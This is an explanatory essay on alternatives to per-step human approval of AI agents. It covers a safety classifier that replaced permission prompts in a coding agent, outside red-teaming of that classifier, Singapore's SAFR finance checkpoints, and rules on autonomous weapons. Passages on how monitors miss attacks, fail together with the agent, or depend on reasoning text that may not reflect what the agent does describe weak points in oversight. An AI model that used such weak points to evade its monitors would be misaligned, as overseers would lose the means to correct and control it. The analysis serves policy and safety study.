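A second AI system can check every action without fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most permission requests in its coding agent with a classifier that blocks commands it judges to be destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. To support the change, Anthropic published an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task. At some point during the task, the researchers replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

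The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers refused about 17% of those that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests, which is good evidence of approval fatigue.

Having people check the commands as well would have added little. The classifier alone caught 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, which would have brought the total to 943.

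Anthropic sells the agent. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose own database was at risk. The 89% is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, because a monitor that blocked everything would catch 100%. Even so, the difference is large. It would be hard to defend a rule that required people to approve each step and prohibited a monitor from doing it.

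People still have to decide what the monitor blocks and find out whether it works. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the classifier. Apollo shared some of its successful attacks, Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks Anthropic had not seen. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Keeping some attacks secret matters because a developer could otherwise fix only the faults it knew about. Anthropic commissioned this test and published the results itself. A regulator could instead require such tests, choose the tester and see the results before the public does.

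A monitor may also fail in the same cases as the agent, particularly if both come from the same developer and were trained on similar data. The organisation can reduce this risk by using a monitor from another developer, but should still test the two together.

Some monitors read the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it acts. IMDA warns that this text may not faithfully explain what the agent does. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. An employer that relies on such a monitor could therefore lose part of its safeguard when the supplier makes a routine upgrade. It would be sensible to retest the monitor whenever the model changes, and to reduce the agent's authority until the results are in.

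Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is good advice, but people get little practice at reviewing when the classifier handles ordinary actions.

### Singapore's safeguards for finance

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework that combines several of these substitutes. The Authority developed it with banks and technology companies. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) describes SAFR as a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. The framework is not regulatory guidance, and the Authority does not present it as a sign of rules to come.

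Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes a four-part safeguard for AI agents. Suppose a bank's agent proposes to pay a supplier. Software first confirms that the agent is on the bank's register, then looks up the controls that apply, which may come from the law, the bank's policies or the customer's instructions. A "disposition engine" compares the payment with those controls and chooses one of four outcomes. Finally, the decision goes into a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

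The engine might allow a routine payment to a known supplier, refuse one that exceeds the customer's limit, and ask a member of staff to review a large payment to a new supplier. The remaining outcome, which the framework calls "observe", lets an action proceed but flags it for monitoring. It suits actions that are slightly unusual but easy for the bank to reverse.

A bank can have the agent record each proposed action, or install a gateway that intercepts the agent's requests to other systems, according to Fintech News Singapore. The gateway is probably harder to evade, because it does not rely on the agent's own reports. But it may provide less information about the reason for each action.

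SAFR does not remove the limit on how much people can review. If an agent proposes 2,000 actions an hour and one employee needs 30 seconds for each case, she can keep up only if the engine sends her at most 6% of them. IMDA's separate framework recommends that systems deny an action by default if no human supervisor is available. This default protects a bank from a bad payment, but too many delays will tempt the bank to loosen the rules. The Business Times piece suggests that banks collect evidence on which checkpoints catch real problems and which only add delay.

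IMDA also recommends tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. Very short response times are a useful warning, but a low override rate proves little by itself. No one has published an independent test of whether either framework prevents harm. The examples in the SAFR paper come from companies such as Mastercard, Visa and the Singaporean bank OCBC, which have an interest in showing that their agents are safe.

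### Weapons that fire before anyone can decide

A warship under attack from several missiles may have only seconds to respond, too little time for its crew to approve each shot. The US Department of Defense addresses this in Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, which requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sets no fixed level and does not require a person to approve each target. A commander may exercise judgement by deciding where to switch the weapon on, for how long and against what.

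The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. Senior officials have to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military uses them.

The directive exempts some defensive weapons from that senior review. To qualify, a weapon must defend a base, a crewed ship or vehicle, or a deployed uncrewed one, and may select only objects as targets, such as incoming missiles. An operator must supervise the weapon and be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage. The directive's other requirements still apply.

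Supervision does not always work. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile. Its operators could have held fire, but they had about a minute to decide. They faced the same difficulty as a recruiter who sees a plausible score, but with much less time and far more to lose by wrongly firing or wrongly holding fire.

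Other governments want binding international rules. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. The talks proceed by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. Their expert group had a mandate to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Many states favour banning weapons that people cannot adequately control and restricting the rest, for example by type of target, area and duration. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly voted by a large majority for further work, with the United States and Russia against. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

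### Is this still human oversight?

Those who count preset limits as human oversight can point out that a person chose every limit and can answer for the choice. Officials who spend months deciding to halt trading after a 7% fall probably decide better than a trader in a falling market. Baum and Laux also count such limits as a form of being on the loop. Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that an organisation's legal duties should follow from its decision to let an agent act without prior review, and that it should define the agent's authority beforehand. A manager could then not avoid responsibility by saying that nobody had approved a particular letter.

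One objection is that such rules keep human oversight in name only. A rejected nurse may learn that managers approved a scoring rule in January, but no one has considered her circumstances. The rule also would not make the rejection a human decision under data protection law, because the British regulator does not treat designing a system as involvement in each case. Artzt and deVadoss accept part of this objection. They want human review above clear thresholds, with a higher standard for decisions about jobs, housing or healthcare. They also regard a power to intervene as meaningless without the information and time to use it.

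Manheim and Homewood (2025) help explain the disagreement in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They say that writers on AI confuse control with oversight, and they classify measures that work in advance or in real time as control. On this view, a cap on rejections is control, while oversight would include checking what happened under the cap and changing it if necessary. A firm that sets its limits once and never looks at the results has some control over the agent but isn't overseeing it.

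It seems right to count rules set in advance as part of human oversight if people measure their effects and have the authority to change them or stop the system. But rules cannot give the nurse a hearing, so a person still has to do that where the law or fairness requires it.

A third view is that an organisation should slow a system down, or not use it, where people cannot review what matters. An article on the legal site Mondaq argues that people can no longer follow the most complex agents with the most serious consequences, and that the technology to monitor them is at least a year behind. It concludes that most companies should begin with simpler agents and wait. Dayos takes this approach on a small scale by keeping its agent out of security changes.

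The usual objection to slowing a system is that delay can also cause harm. A car that waits for permission to brake is more dangerous, and a bank that takes an hour to stop a fraudulent payment may lose the money. Anthropic's experiment also suggests that having a tired person approve each step can be less safe than using a good monitor. But a firm can slow a system without approving each step. It can delay letters or reduce the hourly limit, which gives its monitors, samples and halts time to work.

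Whether a system can slow down for human approval depends partly on who sets its pace. An attacker sets it for a ship's missile defences and a pedestrian in the road sets it for a car's brakes, but the employer sets it for a hiring agent, and applicants get little from the extra speed. If the recruiter's agent waited for her approval, it would drop from 200 actions an hour to 120. The firm would lose some of its savings, but that seems reasonable where a mistake would be serious and irreversible. If people could not prevent such harm even with a slower system, there is a good case for barring the use.

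A firm that slows down alone may lose business to one that doesn't, so a rule for the whole industry would work better than an appeal to restraint. In 2026 some staff and leaders of AI laboratories made a similar argument about AI research, where AI systems do a growing share of building their successors. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to pace the development of its most advanced systems, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, agreed. Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside the companies, and coordination between companies and between governments, because a laboratory that paused alone could not make its competitors pause too.
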